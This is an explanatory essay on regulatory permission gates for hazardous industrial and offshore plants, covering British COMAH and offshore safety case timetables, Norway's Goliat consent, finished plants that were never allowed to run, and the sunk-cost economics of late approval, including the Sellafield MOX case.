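| 5 | Discuss the evidence with HSE and the environmental regulator; apply for planning permission and hazardous substances consent |
| 9 | Notify the authority of the project and send the pre-construction report |
| 15 | Receive the conclusions on the design |
| 17 | Pour the tank's foundations, if the planning decisions have arrived |
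| 24 | Send the local authority the information for its emergency plan |
| 25 | Send the pre-operation report |
| 31 | Receive the conclusions on operation |
| 33 | Let in the first ammonia, after testing the tank and replacing the air inside with nitrogen |

A store for 60 tonnes of hydrogen would go through the same steps. The design questions would concern fire and explosion more than poisoning, such as whether to use many small high-pressure vessels or one tank of liquid at −253°C.

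Unlike US reactor rules, the regulations do not define construction. Clearing the site for an ammonia store is arguably preparation, while pouring the tank's foundations is plainly construction, and a company would be wise to agree the boundary with the authority in writing. Regulation 9 does not stop the company from ordering the tank, and so committing a good deal of money, while it waits.

The regulations also do not define when a newly built plant starts operating. The first delivery of ammonia is the sensible point to treat as the start, because a leak can kill people from then on.

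Two steps in the timetable are weak. The local authority has six months to write its plan for protecting people outside the site, or up to nine if the competent authority agrees, but regulation 9 does not require that plan to be finished before the first filling. The company writes its pre-operation report eight months before the tank receives ammonia, when much of the plant is unfinished. In its older guide, HSE promised an inspection six to nine months after the review of a safety report. On this timetable, that could be four to seven months after the first filling, unless inspectors chose to go sooner.

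### The American review before startup

In the United States the company does the final check itself. The federal process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, requires a pre-startup safety review before a company puts a highly hazardous chemical into a new process, or into one it has changed significantly. The review must confirm that:

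- the builders followed the design specifications
- adequate procedures are in place for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies
- the company has analysed the hazards of a new process and dealt with the recommendations
- the company has trained every worker who will run the process.

The company does not have to send the review to the government or wait for a reply. The Environmental Protection Agency separately requires a risk management plan by the time the chemical is on site, but does not approve it first.

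| | Great Britain | Ireland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia on site that triggers the check | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | About 4.5 tonnes |
| Who judges the plant before it starts | HSE and the environmental regulator | Health and Safety Authority | The company |
| First compulsory check | Before construction | Before construction | Before the chemical enters the process |
| What lets the company start | Receiving the conclusions | A positive conclusion and permission | Completing its own review |

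The American rule has the advantages of covering far smaller sites and letting reviewers walk around the finished plant. But it depends on the company doing the review. Federal investigators found that before the 2005 explosion at Texas City, BP had not done the pre-startup review its own rules required. Because the review comes after construction, reviewers can find a missing valve but are unlikely to recommend a different site.

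### Where the British gate is weak

A company submits its first safety report after making its most important choices, because the report depends on a site, a type of storage and equipment specifications. An assessor who would prefer a different kind of tank is asking the company to redo a year's work. The authority still has a strong position, since the company has built nothing and cannot yet make a reverse risk argument. Britton wrote that the authority is likely to challenge an operator that has passed over a safer option, for example because of cost. Early meetings help most here. In its guide, HSE offers new operators advice on their proposed controls, but the law does not require them to ask for it.

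Under COMAH, lower-tier sites do not have to wait for the authority's conclusions before construction or operation. A company planning to store 190 tonnes of ammonia, for example, must only notify the authority before construction and write a major accident prevention policy among its other duties. A release from that store could be nearly as bad as one from a store at the upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes. Any threshold creates this problem, and the authority would struggle to review every smaller site as closely. The threshold also gives companies a reason to store less, which is usually safer.

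Smaller stores do need hazardous substances consent, which is required for ammonia from 50 tonnes. The Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990 and its Scottish equivalent make it an offence to keep more than the set quantity on a site without consent. HSE advises the planning authority on the risk that would remain for people nearby even if the operator obeyed every safety law. Consent therefore does not show that the operator has done all it reasonably can to make the plant safe.

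The consent and safety report processes rely on much of the same information, and they can conflict. A consent can fix the quantity and position of the storage. If COMAH assessors later want the tank somewhere else, the company may need to change its consent, its planning permission or both. The 1999 regulations let operators meet part of the safety report's requirements by referring to their consent application. The 2015 regulations allow cross-references only to documents that the operator has sent to the environmental regulator under its permitting rules, and only with the authority's agreement.

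Planning authorities may also have to decide an application before anyone has settled whether COMAH applies. Anwick Parish Council (2026), in Lincolnshire, argued that COMAH might apply to a proposed biogas plant, and that this affected both whether the site was suitable and whether any planning decision would be lawful. A developer can avoid much of this dispute by working out its maximum inventory of dangerous substances, including gases that could form in an accident, before applying for planning permission.

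## Acceptance gates in the life of an offshore installation

A British offshore operator must wait for the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas a chemical company must wait only for the regulator's conclusions. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), running a platform without an accepted safety case carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the energy ministry's offshore environmental regulator.

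The table gives the main gates. The regulator can agree to a shorter notice period for any of them.

| Step | What the company sends | Minimum notice | What it must wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new platform | Design notification | Enough to use comments made within three months | Comments, which are not a veto |
| First production | Safety case | Six months | Acceptance |
| Drilling a well | Notification | 21 days | No objection |
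| Altering a well from the platform without drilling | Notification | 10 days | No objection |
| Working jointly with another installation | Notification | 21 days | No objection |
| Material change | Revised safety case | Three months, or six weeks for joint work | Acceptance |
| Operating a mobile rig in British waters | Safety case | Three months before the rig moves there | Acceptance |
| Converting a rig into a production platform | Design notification, then revised safety case | Three months for the revised case | Acceptance |
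| Dismantling a fixed platform | Revised safety case | Three months | Acceptance |

### From the first drawings to first gas

Suppose a gas platform will stand on the bed of the North Sea and start producing on 1 October 2031. The operator's first formal step with the safety regulator is to send a design notification describing the planned platform. The notification need only include what the operator can reasonably provide at that stage. The operator must send it before submitting its field development plan to the North Sea Transition Authority (formerly the Oil and Gas Authority), which decides whether companies may develop a field.

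The regulator must reply with comments or state that it has none. The operator must take any comments into account in its safety case, but the regulator cannot reject the design at this stage. *Design and Relocation Notifications* accordingly states that HSE's specialists "inspect" notifications, whereas they assess and accept safety cases. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* leaves the choice of design to the company. Inspectors may offer guidance but must still judge whether the company has met its legal duties.

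Two other controls apply while the platform is under construction. Until it receives the safety case, the regulator can demand any document that might be relevant to it. The operator must also set up a verification scheme before it completes the design. Under this scheme, an independent specialist examines the parts of the platform that could cause a major accident or are meant to prevent one. The specialist studies drawings and watches work in progress, but reports to the operator, which also sets the criteria for choosing the specialist.

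The safety case has to reach the regulator by 1 April 2031, and HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets the assessors' timetable from then. They spend the first fortnight on an initial review and send back any case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then read the parts assigned to them and should raise any problems by day 85 (25 June). The operator answers by day 104, and the regulator decides between days 176 and 180, in late September. The law doesn't oblige the regulator to decide within six months. If the assessment runs late, HSE asks the operator to agree to an extension, and the operator has little reason to refuse because it cannot produce without acceptance.

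By the time the assessors raise problems, the platform will probably already be at sea, because companies prefer to do heavy lifts in the calmer summer months. Its crew may also be living on board. The law treats a platform as operating only when oil or gas first comes aboard, or when drilling from it first risks releasing either. Until then, workers can spend months connecting pipes and testing equipment without an accepted safety case, though other offshore safety law, including rules on fire and evacuation, still applies.

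### Drilling and joint operations

Suppose that in 2036 the operator hires a mobile rig to drill another well beside the platform. The operator must notify the regulator at least 21 days before drilling starts. The notification must include a statement, made after the operator has considered an independent well examiner's reports, that the well's design and its barriers against a loss of control are suitable for all the conditions the operator expects.

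The rig and the platform also count as carrying out a combined operation, because a fire or blowout on one could endanger people on the other. This needs its own notification, also 21 days ahead, which one company can send for both. If the joint work materially changes the platform's safety case, the operator must send a revised case six weeks ahead and wait for acceptance.

The regulator can stop the work from starting by objecting to either notification. It can also halt work that has begun if it concludes that the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient. But the company does not need a reply to start, so drilling can go ahead even if nobody has read the notification. A platform, by contrast, stays shut if the regulator is too busy to read its safety case.

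A well can cause as serious an accident as anything else on the platform, but under the regulations no well operation counts as a material change, so well operations face a lighter gate. This is easiest to defend for routine work on existing wells. Companies do such work often, and a three-month wait each time might lead them to put off repairs. It is harder to defend for drilling into unfamiliar rock, where the check works only if the regulator spots a problem within three weeks.

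### Deciding whether a change is material

An operator alters a platform throughout the platform's life and must revise the safety case when appropriate. It can make most revisions itself, but a revision that makes a material change has no legal effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change. In most other cases, the operator is the first to judge whether a change is material.

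HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) describes a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. A change can be material even if reassessing the risks leads to no new precautions. HSE's examples include a larger stock of oil or gas, new technology, a new operator, a major change of contractor and use beyond the original design life. HSE wrote the sheet because some companies still had difficulty deciding whether a change was material.

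*Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the trade association OEUK, quotes much the same test from HSE's guide to the 2015 regulations. It gives examples, each with a default answer on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no", and lists factors that could change each answer.

Two invented cases show why the answer can be hard to settle. In the first, the operator replaces a worn separator, a vessel that separates gas from liquid, with one that holds 18 tonnes of flammable material instead of 16. If the accepted fire calculations were based on 20 tonnes, that basis still holds and the operator could reasonably go ahead. If they were based on 16, a fire might outlast the protection on a nearby wall, and the operator should wait for acceptance.

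In the second case, the operator replaces the contractor that maintains its emergency shutdown valves but changes no equipment. If the same technicians transfer to the new firm and follow the same procedures, little has changed except the contract. If the new firm brings its own supervisors and system for authorising dangerous work, the safety case no longer describes who prevents an accident. Many real changes would fall between these, with some staff transferring and some procedures changing.

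HSE encourages companies to discuss doubtful cases with it, and can challenge a decision that a change is not material. A company that wrongly treats a change as minor risks prosecution, because it must still follow its old safety case. The regulator can direct the company to revise its safety case, giving reasons and at least 28 days to do so. If the regulator rejects the revision, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the platform must stop operating. The company can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stands in the meantime. For oil and gas, the Secretary of State's own officials help make the original decision.

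Small changes can add up to a large one, as at nuclear sites. The operator must review the whole safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. This helps to catch accumulated changes, but HSE tells its assessors that they need not reassess information it has already accepted. Assessors may consider how a change affects other parts of the safety case, but only if they notice the connection.

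### Dismantling, mobile rigs and conversions

When the gas runs out, the operator must revise the safety case again and wait for acceptance before dismantling the platform. The main dangers are now heavy lifts and weakened structures. The regulator has some leverage, because the operator may have booked an expensive lifting vessel and want to avoid delay. But refusing permission leaves an ageing platform in the sea, so the regulator has reason to help the operator reach an acceptable plan.

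The owner of a mobile drilling rig hires it out and is responsible for its safety case, which must cover every operation the rig can perform. Once the regulator has accepted the case, the rig can move from job to job, and the notification for each well covers local conditions. Owners do not have to submit a design notification, so a rig may have worked elsewhere for years before the British regulator first examines it.

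If someone converts a rig into a production platform, the design notification must come before the conversion design is complete. The operator then sends the revised safety case three months before production, half the notice required for a new platform. The regulator already has an accepted case to start from, but production adds new equipment. A rig that extracts oil or gas for no more than 90 days to test a well does not count as a production platform.

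### Carbon storage and hydrogen

The same gates have applied since 6 April 2026 to offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, as HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains. HSE regulates these installations without the environmental regulator. The design notification is not tied to a field development plan, but the company must still send it early enough to use HSE's comments.

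The extension does not fit hydrogen well in places. The regulations define the start of production by the arrival of petroleum, which a hydrogen platform may never handle, so a company should agree the starting point with HSE. An oil and gas licence holder must make sure that any operator it appoints is capable, but for hydrogen the regulations define the operator and the licence holder as the same company, so the rule provides no outside check on its competence.

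### Norway's consents

Companies need consent from Norway's safety regulator for exploration drilling and manned diving, and before they put an installation into use, modify it substantially, run it beyond its design life or remove it. Some consents are narrow, such as one NS Energy reported for a few weeks of diving at the Goliat field in 2017, to a maximum depth of 25 metres. The government must also approve a field's development plan before companies build, and Parliament considers the largest projects.

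Britain's regulator accepts a document that the company must then follow. Norway's regulator considers the company's application and decides whether it trusts the company to carry out the activity within the rules.

Norway has a gate that Britain lacks, a separate consent to use a platform's living quarters and cranes before the platform itself. The Italian company Eni received this consent for the Goliat platform on 20 April 2015, just after the platform arrived in Norway, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA), as the regulator was then called. Consent to use the platform itself came nine months later.

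### Goliat

Goliat is an oil field in the Barents Sea with a floating platform that produces, stores and unloads oil. Eni owned 65 per cent of the field and the Norwegian company Statoil owned the rest. They had planned to start production in 2013, according to Offshore Energy's *Eni edges closer to Goliat production, after consent granted*.

In 2012, 2014 and 2015, the PSA audited the handling of goods and loads on Goliat. In June 2015 it found that Eni had not corrected many of the faults identified earlier. Inspectors returned on 5–7 January 2016. On 7 January, Eni sent the PSA a list of the remaining work, some of which it would do after production began, according to Oilfield Technology's *Use of Goliat FPSO approved*.

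The PSA gave its consent on 19 January, with conditions. Statoil had to verify the remaining work, and Eni had to confirm in writing that the platform was ready, as Offshore Engineer's *Goliat first oil creeps closer* reported. The regulator had therefore agreed to the start-up before seeing the finished platform, and left the last check to the two companies that would profit from the start-up. Statoil had the expertise to check Eni's work, but it lost income every day the field stood idle.

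About three weeks later the PSA issued orders to Eni following the January audit, according to Offshore Engineer's *Eni gets Goliat orders from PSA* (2016). Eni had left many logistics faults uncorrected through several audits. That gave the PSA a reason to doubt Eni's promises about the rest of the work, although it could reasonably have thought that the faults did not justify keeping the platform shut, since most would endanger individual workers but not the whole crew.

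Production began in March 2016. In June a wire rope struck a deck operator on the head and seriously injured him, according to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of the investigation of the incident with a serious personal injury*. The platform also had seven leaks of oil or gas that year. Offshore Engineer's *PSA audits Goliat facility* (2017) reported that a follow-up audit in early 2017 found a shortcoming in platform workers' knowledge of the status of its safety systems.

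In September 2017 the PSA audited Goliat's electrical safety, including the motors designed not to ignite surrounding gas. The fault rate was 38 per cent, and Eni rated 3.5 per cent as serious, according to Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Goliat to restart production*. The PSA ordered Eni to stop production on 6 October and survey every possible ignition source linked to the motors. It allowed full production again in December, after Eni made the modifications, Oil & Gas Journal's *PSA* (2017) reported.

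The motor faults do not prove that the consent was wrong, because some could have developed during 18 months in salt air. However, the Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* (2019) concluded that the PSA was wrong to consent to the start before Eni had properly guaranteed the platform's safety. In the cases studied, the PSA's supervision had little effect on how companies dealt with safety problems, though it generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well.

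The auditors also found that companies had often broken the rules and that supervision based on trust had proved unreliable, according to Radio Canada International's *Report blasts Norway’s oil regulator for poor safety on Norwegian shelf* (2019). They examined only a few cases, including an incident on a drilling rig, so their findings don't show how the PSA performed on average.

Anne Myhrvold, director general of the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA), admitted in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Honestly speaking* that the finding about limited effect was tough to read. The PSA responded that it had already started addressing most of the criticisms after a government white paper the previous spring.

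### A late decision and an early warning

Goliat passed more gates than a British platform would have, and still started up with work unfinished. The same could happen in Britain, where a safety case can rely on measures that the operator "will" take and the regulations do not require an inspector to see the finished platform before first gas. The PSA was wrong to grant consent based on promises from a company that had repeatedly failed to fix known faults. Another gate would not have helped if the PSA had released it on the same basis.

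A further problem is that the British regulator makes its first binding decision after the operator has spent most of the money and can no longer easily move the living quarters or the gas equipment. Correcting a poor layout would then mean rebuilding much of the platform, so the operator can make a reverse risk argument for leaving it alone. An unsafe platform can still fail to win acceptance at this stage, and the owners of Norway's Yme platform had to scrap it before it produced any oil. But a regulator will rarely want to force an owner to scrap a platform because its layout is merely worse than it should have been.

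The design notification reduces this risk because the regulator puts its concerns in writing before the field development plan. An operator that ignores them cannot later claim surprise, and knows that the same regulator will judge its safety case. This gives the operator a strong incentive to deal with serious objections, but a much weaker one to make improvements that the regulator would like but would not refuse a finished platform for lacking.

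A veto at the design stage would give the regulator more power, but the regulator would have to accept or reject a design with many details still missing. Having accepted the layout, it would also find it harder to object later. A smaller change, similar to the chemical industry's wait before construction, would be to require offshore operators to answer each comment in writing before construction starts. The regulator could then challenge a weak answer while the platform was still being designed. At present the operator can leave its answer until the safety case, which may arrive only six months before production.

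## Finished plants that were never allowed to run

A regulator or government can still refuse permission late in a project. Between 1978 and 2013, five large projects ended after the owners had built the plant or installed it at sea, but before it entered normal service.

| Plant | Money involved | What stopped it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, Austria | 5.2 billion schillings, about €1.4 billion after inflation | Referendum, 1978 | Voters |
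| Shoreham, New York | $6 billion | Dispute over emergency planning, then a deal to close, 1989 | State governor and owner |
| Kalkar, Germany | About 7 billion Deutschmarks | State withheld the last licences; project ended in 1991 | State government, then federal government and companies |
| Bataan, Philippines | Over $2.3 billion | Presidential decision, 1986 | President |
| Yme, Norway | $470 million settlement | Doubts about the structure, 2012–13 | Operator and supplier |

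### Five plants and who stopped them

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered the Zwentendorf reactor, and construction began in April 1972. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of voters rejected a law allowing nuclear power, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The vote was on nuclear power in general, and partly on Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so the result is very little evidence of whether Zwentendorf was safe. Kreisky stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power that December.

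The safety regulator, the NRC, licensed the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island despite opposition from the county and state. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required workable plans for evacuating people near a reactor. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate the area safely, and the county and the state refused to take part in planning. The NRC still let the owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, test the reactor at up to 5 per cent power. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own plan, on the assumption that officials would respond in a real emergency. It licensed Shoreham for full power in April 1989, when the company was already settling the plant's closure with Governor Mario Cuomo. Electricity customers paid most of the cost. The brief tests had made the reactor radioactive, which complicated the dismantling.

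Kalkar was a 327-megawatt fast breeder, a sodium-cooled reactor designed to make more plutonium than it used. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia licensed it in stages. By the time the plant was complete, the state government had turned against the project, and it withheld the licences to load fuel and operate, citing safety. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could instruct the state on licensing, so the refusal might not have lasted. But in 1991 the federal government and the companies abandoned the reactor, which was expensive to maintain and no longer looked economic.

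President Ferdinand Marcos's government began building the Bataan nuclear plant in 1976. Critics objected to the price and to the risk from earthquakes and a nearby volcano. Corazon Aquino took office two months before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. She mothballed the plant before any fuel was loaded, citing safety and cost. The Philippines kept repaying the loans until 2007.

At Yme, an old Norwegian oil field, the operator, Talisman, halted its own project. The partners had approved the field's redevelopment in 2007 and expected production in 2009, according to Energy Voice. In July 2012 Talisman evacuated about 140 workers after finding cracks in the grouting around the platform's legs. In a letter to the Norwegian safety regulator, reported by gCaptain, it warned that the platform could drop vertically or tip over. Independent studies had also found that the platform still needed substantial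 work to meet Norwegian specifications, according to Offshore Energy's *Yme MOPUstor Platform Evacuated (Norway)*.

The supplier, SBM Offshore, agreed to a $470 million settlement and the scrapping of the platform, according to Offshore Engineer's *Troubled Yme to be scrapped*. The platform stood empty until August 2016, when a ship removed all 13,500 tonnes in one lift. The removal also needed official consent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Yme platform removed in a single lift* (2016).

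### Safety, politics and owners giving up

No specialist safety regulator issued a final refusal for any of these five plants. Kalkar came closest, since the state was the licensing authority, but its ministers also opposed the technology. Voters and politicians stopped Zwentendorf and Bataan, and Shoreham closed because local politicians would not cooperate with a plant that the NRC was willing to license. Safety was most clearly the reason at Yme, where the owners gave up before the regulator had to decide.

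One reason is that an owner can usually repair a safety fault. In January 1984 a US licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. The company reinspected the work, the board approved the plant that October, and Byron has run for decades. Repairs could not have satisfied a voter who opposed nuclear power or a county that thought its roads were too narrow. The other reason is that the case for approving a plant gets stronger as the owner spends more on it.

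### Why a bad project can become worth finishing

Suppose a plant will bring benefits worth £1.2 billion over its life, cost £1 billion to build and cause expected harm of £300 million to its neighbours. Before construction, the cost and harm total £1.3 billion, which is more than the benefits, so a government weighing them should refuse permission. Once the plant is finished, the £1 billion has been spent whatever the government decides. It should now approve the plant, because the benefits exceed the expected harm.

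Neither decision is mistaken. The plant is as dangerous as its design showed, and nobody has learned anything new. The answer also changes well before the plant is finished.

| Already spent | Still to spend | Remaining cost plus harm | Decision, with benefits of 12 | Harm at which the decision is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | Refuse | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | Evenly balanced | 3 |
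| 5 | 5 | 8 | Approve | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | Approve | 12 |

This project reaches the balance point with only a tenth of its budget. The last column is more worrying because it shows that a government that reasons correctly will accept six times as much harm from a finished plant as from a proposed one.

The owner can work this out in advance. If it receives all the benefits and doesn't pay for the harm, it gains 2 by building while its neighbours lose 3, so it will build if it expects approval. The government could threaten to refuse the finished plant, but the owner knows that refusal would throw away a net benefit of 9. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using houses on a flood plain. People would not build there if they knew the government would never put up dams, but once the houses exist, the government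 has good reason to protect them.

The example assumes that none of the 10 can be recovered. If the owner could sell the parts for 4, running the plant would mean giving up that 4, and the comparison would be 7 against 12. The example also assumes that the decision is made by weighing costs against benefits, whereas a fixed safety limit doesn't change with spending. The British ALARP test falls between these two approaches because it leaves room for reverse risk arguments.

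### Sunk-cost bias

Sunk-cost bias means treating money already spent as a reason to continue. Suppose late tests raise the expected harm in the example from 3 to 14. The finished plant should then stay shut, because the harm exceeds the benefit of 12. Approving it to avoid wasting the 10 already spent would be a mistake.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just brought out a better one. When the company had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the last million. When it had spent nothing on such a plane, only 10 of 60 chose to put its last million into one. Arkes and Blumer also gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price went to more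 plays in the first half of the season, though not reliably more in the second.

Later experiments weakened the result. In work published in 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the money spent on a project from how close it was to completion, and found that closeness to completion explained most of the effect. Wanting to finish a nearly finished job can be sensible. In experiments reported in 2007, Daniel Friedman and colleagues had people search for treasure in a computer game for real money, and found only small and erratic effects.

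Regulators also differ from these volunteers because they didn't spend the money, but they may still have earlier decisions to defend. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose which division of a company to fund, learned how it had done, and then divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million, several million more than the other groups. An official who approved a plant's foundations is in a similar position when the finished plant turns out to have a fault. Giving the final decision to someone who took no part in the earlier ones would reduce this bias, but the sound argument in the worked example would still apply.

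### The Sellafield MOX plant

State-owned British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) built a plant at Sellafield to turn recovered plutonium into mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for reactors. Under European law, this new radiation practice had to be justified, as new reactor designs do. According to edie's *Further consultation for Sellafield’s MOX plant*, the plant cost £300 million to build, and BNFL applied to the Environment Agency in November 1996 for approval to operate it.

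The agency brought in PA Consulting, which left out the building costs because BNFL had already paid them. PA modelled more than 2,000 combinations of prices, sales and costs, and put the average gain from running the plant at £230 million in today's money. PA thought a gain below £100 million was very unlikely, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 1998 the agency proposed to approve the plant.

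Opponents thought the agency was accepting the plant because it had already been built, and the agency partly agreed. It told ministers it was concerned about the timing of the application. It had no power to require an application before construction, so it could not consider the whole economic case. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency asked for the law to change.

Ministers had the final decision. A second consultancy, Arthur D. Little, estimated that running the plant would bring a gain of £216 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 3 October 2001 the environment and health secretaries declared MOX manufacture justified. HSE, then the nuclear safety regulator, allowed BNFL to start testing with plutonium on 19 December, as Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 February 2002 vol 379 c748W* (2002).

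By then the sunk costs, including preparing the plant for production, had reached £470 million, according to The Irish Times' *BNFL claims the £470m 'sunk' in MOX plant is not relevant*. Subtracting them from Arthur D. Little's estimate turns a gain of £216 million into a loss of £254 million. The two figures may not use the same year's prices, but the gap is large enough to make the plant a real version of the worked example.

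Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace took the ministers to court. They argued that the timing of an application should not determine its result, because an applicant could then improve its chances by waiting until it had spent most of the money (InforMEA, a database of environmental law, has a summary). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the implementation of Council Directive 96/29/Euratom* (1998) had already advised governments to decide as early as possible, to reduce the influence of costs already incurred.

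The High Court rejected the challenge, and the judge noted that nobody had accused BNFL of bad faith in applying late, according to The Irish Times' *Environmentalists lose Sellafield case*. The Court of Appeal agreed that ministers could ignore the £470 million. One judge wrote that counting it would "sacrifice reason on the altar of blind theory", The Independent reported. But Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth and another)* explains that the court also held that ministers could not ignore the capital costs of plants not yet built, which the campaigners called a partial victory. On the figures available in 2001, the same plant would have struggled to win approval if it had not already been built.

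The plant made only a small fraction of the fuel BNFL had planned, and in August 2011 its owner decided to close it. A parliamentary committee later put its cost at some £1 billion and called it "problematic", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.K. plutonium re-use policy slammed in House of Commons report* (2014). Ministers had been right to disregard the sunk costs, but both consultants had badly overestimated what the plant would earn. If approval had come before construction, the forecast earnings would have had to cover another £470 million, and someone might have examined the forecast more closely.

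### Earlier gates

Britain has since rewritten its justification rules, and under regulations of 2004 nobody may carry out a new type of radiation practice until the government has found it justified. The UK government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), adds that the deciding authority must be separate from anyone promoting the practice.

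The rules still have two gaps. The first is that they forbid a practice until ministers have justified it, but a practice starts only when radiation can expose someone, so a company could in principle build first and apply later, as BNFL did. Reactor developers apply early because their investors insist on it. The second gap is that, under the guidance, a type of practice that ministers have already justified needs no new decision. The 2001 decision covered MOX manufacture, so a second MOX plant could arguably rely on it without anyone weighing its construction cost. The campaigners raised this possibility in court, and the judges dismissed it because Sellafield was the only plant under consideration. But by 2014 the government's preferred option for Britain's plutonium was to turn it into MOX fuel. Ministers can review an old decision if important new evidence appears, and the first plant's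 record would surely qualify.

An early gate also has to come before serious spending. In the worked example, a developer that spent a tenth of the budget on site works and long-lead equipment before the gate would already have reached the balance point. This is the best argument for bans on early commitments, such as Finland's, and a reason to be careful about allowing more work before a licence.

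Early approval does not prevent late refusal. Austria's parliament had endorsed Zwentendorf, and Shoreham had a construction permit years before Three Mile Island changed the rules on evacuation. The US change to combined licences left opponents fewer issues to raise at the end, but voters can still reject a plant and another accident can still happen.

### Spending at the owner's risk

Some regulators let a company build before it has permission if it declares that it accepts the risk of losing the money. The declaration answers complaints of unfairness and may defeat a claim for compensation. But it doesn't change the comparison of 3 against 12, because the money has been spent, whoever agreed to risk it. BNFL had in effect built at its own risk, and its lawyer still told the Court of Appeal that refusing the plant would be "economic madness".

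The risk deters the owner only if refusal is a real possibility. In the example, an owner that expects benefits of 12 and pays 10 loses money on average if the chance of refusal is above one in six. A government that always weighs future costs and benefits correctly would never refuse this plant, so the owner faces no risk of refusal. Making the owner accept the risk may work better where the final test is a fixed safety standard, since the owner cannot count on its spending to improve its chances.

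### Keeping construction costs out of the decision

The campaigners in the MOX case wanted ministers to assess the finished plant as if BNFL had not yet built it. In the example, this would mean refusing a plant that is now worth 9 more than the harm it causes. Deterring a similar project in future would save society 1, so the refusal would leave society better off only if it deterred more than nine such projects. A government might do better if it announced the rule in advance and never had to use it, but it would face strong pressure to make an exception for the first finished plant.

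A fixed safety limit is easier to defend. If the limit on harm were 2, the plant in the example would fail at every stage, and the owner would have to make it safer or lose it. The owner of a finished plant has good reason to pay for the improvement, as at Byron. Some late refusals would still waste sound plants, and the regulator has to set the limit before it knows which plants those will be.

Courts can also decide whether a permit is lawful without considering money or whether the plant is worth running. Mülheim-Kärlich, a German reactor that took 11 years to build, began commercial operation in August 1987 and shut in September 1988 because of defects in its construction permit. Its owner fought for another ten years to restart it, but the courts never allowed it.

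### Who pays for a refusal

Compensation changes both sides' incentives. If the state pays the owner's full costs, the owner can build early without risk, and the government has to pay for every refusal. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that landowners who expect full compensation may build too much on land the state might take. With no compensation, a government could approve a plant, let a company spend billions and then reverse its decision at no cost, so investors would demand a higher return or stay away.

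It makes sense to separate these cases by fault. A state that reverses its own approval for political reasons, as Austria did, should bear most of the loss. An owner that built before getting approval, or built badly, should bear its own loss, and can try to recover some of it from its suppliers, as Yme's owners did. Shoreham is harder to classify, because the company continued after the county's objections were clear, but the NRC had licensed the work.

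Charging the owner for harm would deal with the problem most directly. If the company in the example had to pay its neighbours for the expected harm of 3, it would face costs of 13 for benefits of 12, and would not start building even if it were certain of approval. This works for routine pollution but much less well for a rare catastrophe, because a bankrupt owner cannot pay and nuclear liability laws usually limit what the owner owes.

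## Whether permission gates cause delay and extra cost

Late refusals are rare. Companies complain far more often that regulation makes their projects slow and expensive, and they use the phrase "regulatory delay" for several different things:

- Waiting: the company has finished a stage and sent in its evidence, but cannot continue until the regulator answers.
- Required rework: the regulator finds a fault or changes a rule, and the company has to redo finished work.
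- Advance redesign: the company changes its design before building, because a rule demands it or because it expects the regulator to object.
- Interest: the owner keeps paying for the money it has spent until the plant earns something.

A permission gate itself causes only the time spent waiting for approval. Rework and redesign result mostly from the standards the gate enforces, which would apply without it, although a gate makes them harder to ignore. Interest adds to the cost of any delay, whoever caused it.

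### What a wait costs

The interest on a wait is the money already spent, multiplied by the yearly interest rate and the length of the wait in years. At 7 per cent, a three-month wait on £10 billion costs 10 billion × 0.07 × 0.25, or £175 million. On £1 billion it costs £17.5 million.

| Already spent | 15-day wait | Three-month wait | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | £2.9 million | £17.5 million | £70 million |
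| £10 billion | £29 million | £175 million | £700 million |

At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the £175 million would fall to £100 million. The table leaves out the wages of idle crews. Adding lost electricity sales would mostly count the same loss twice, because a plant that starts late can usually keep running to a later date, and the interest already covers the cost of waiting for the income.

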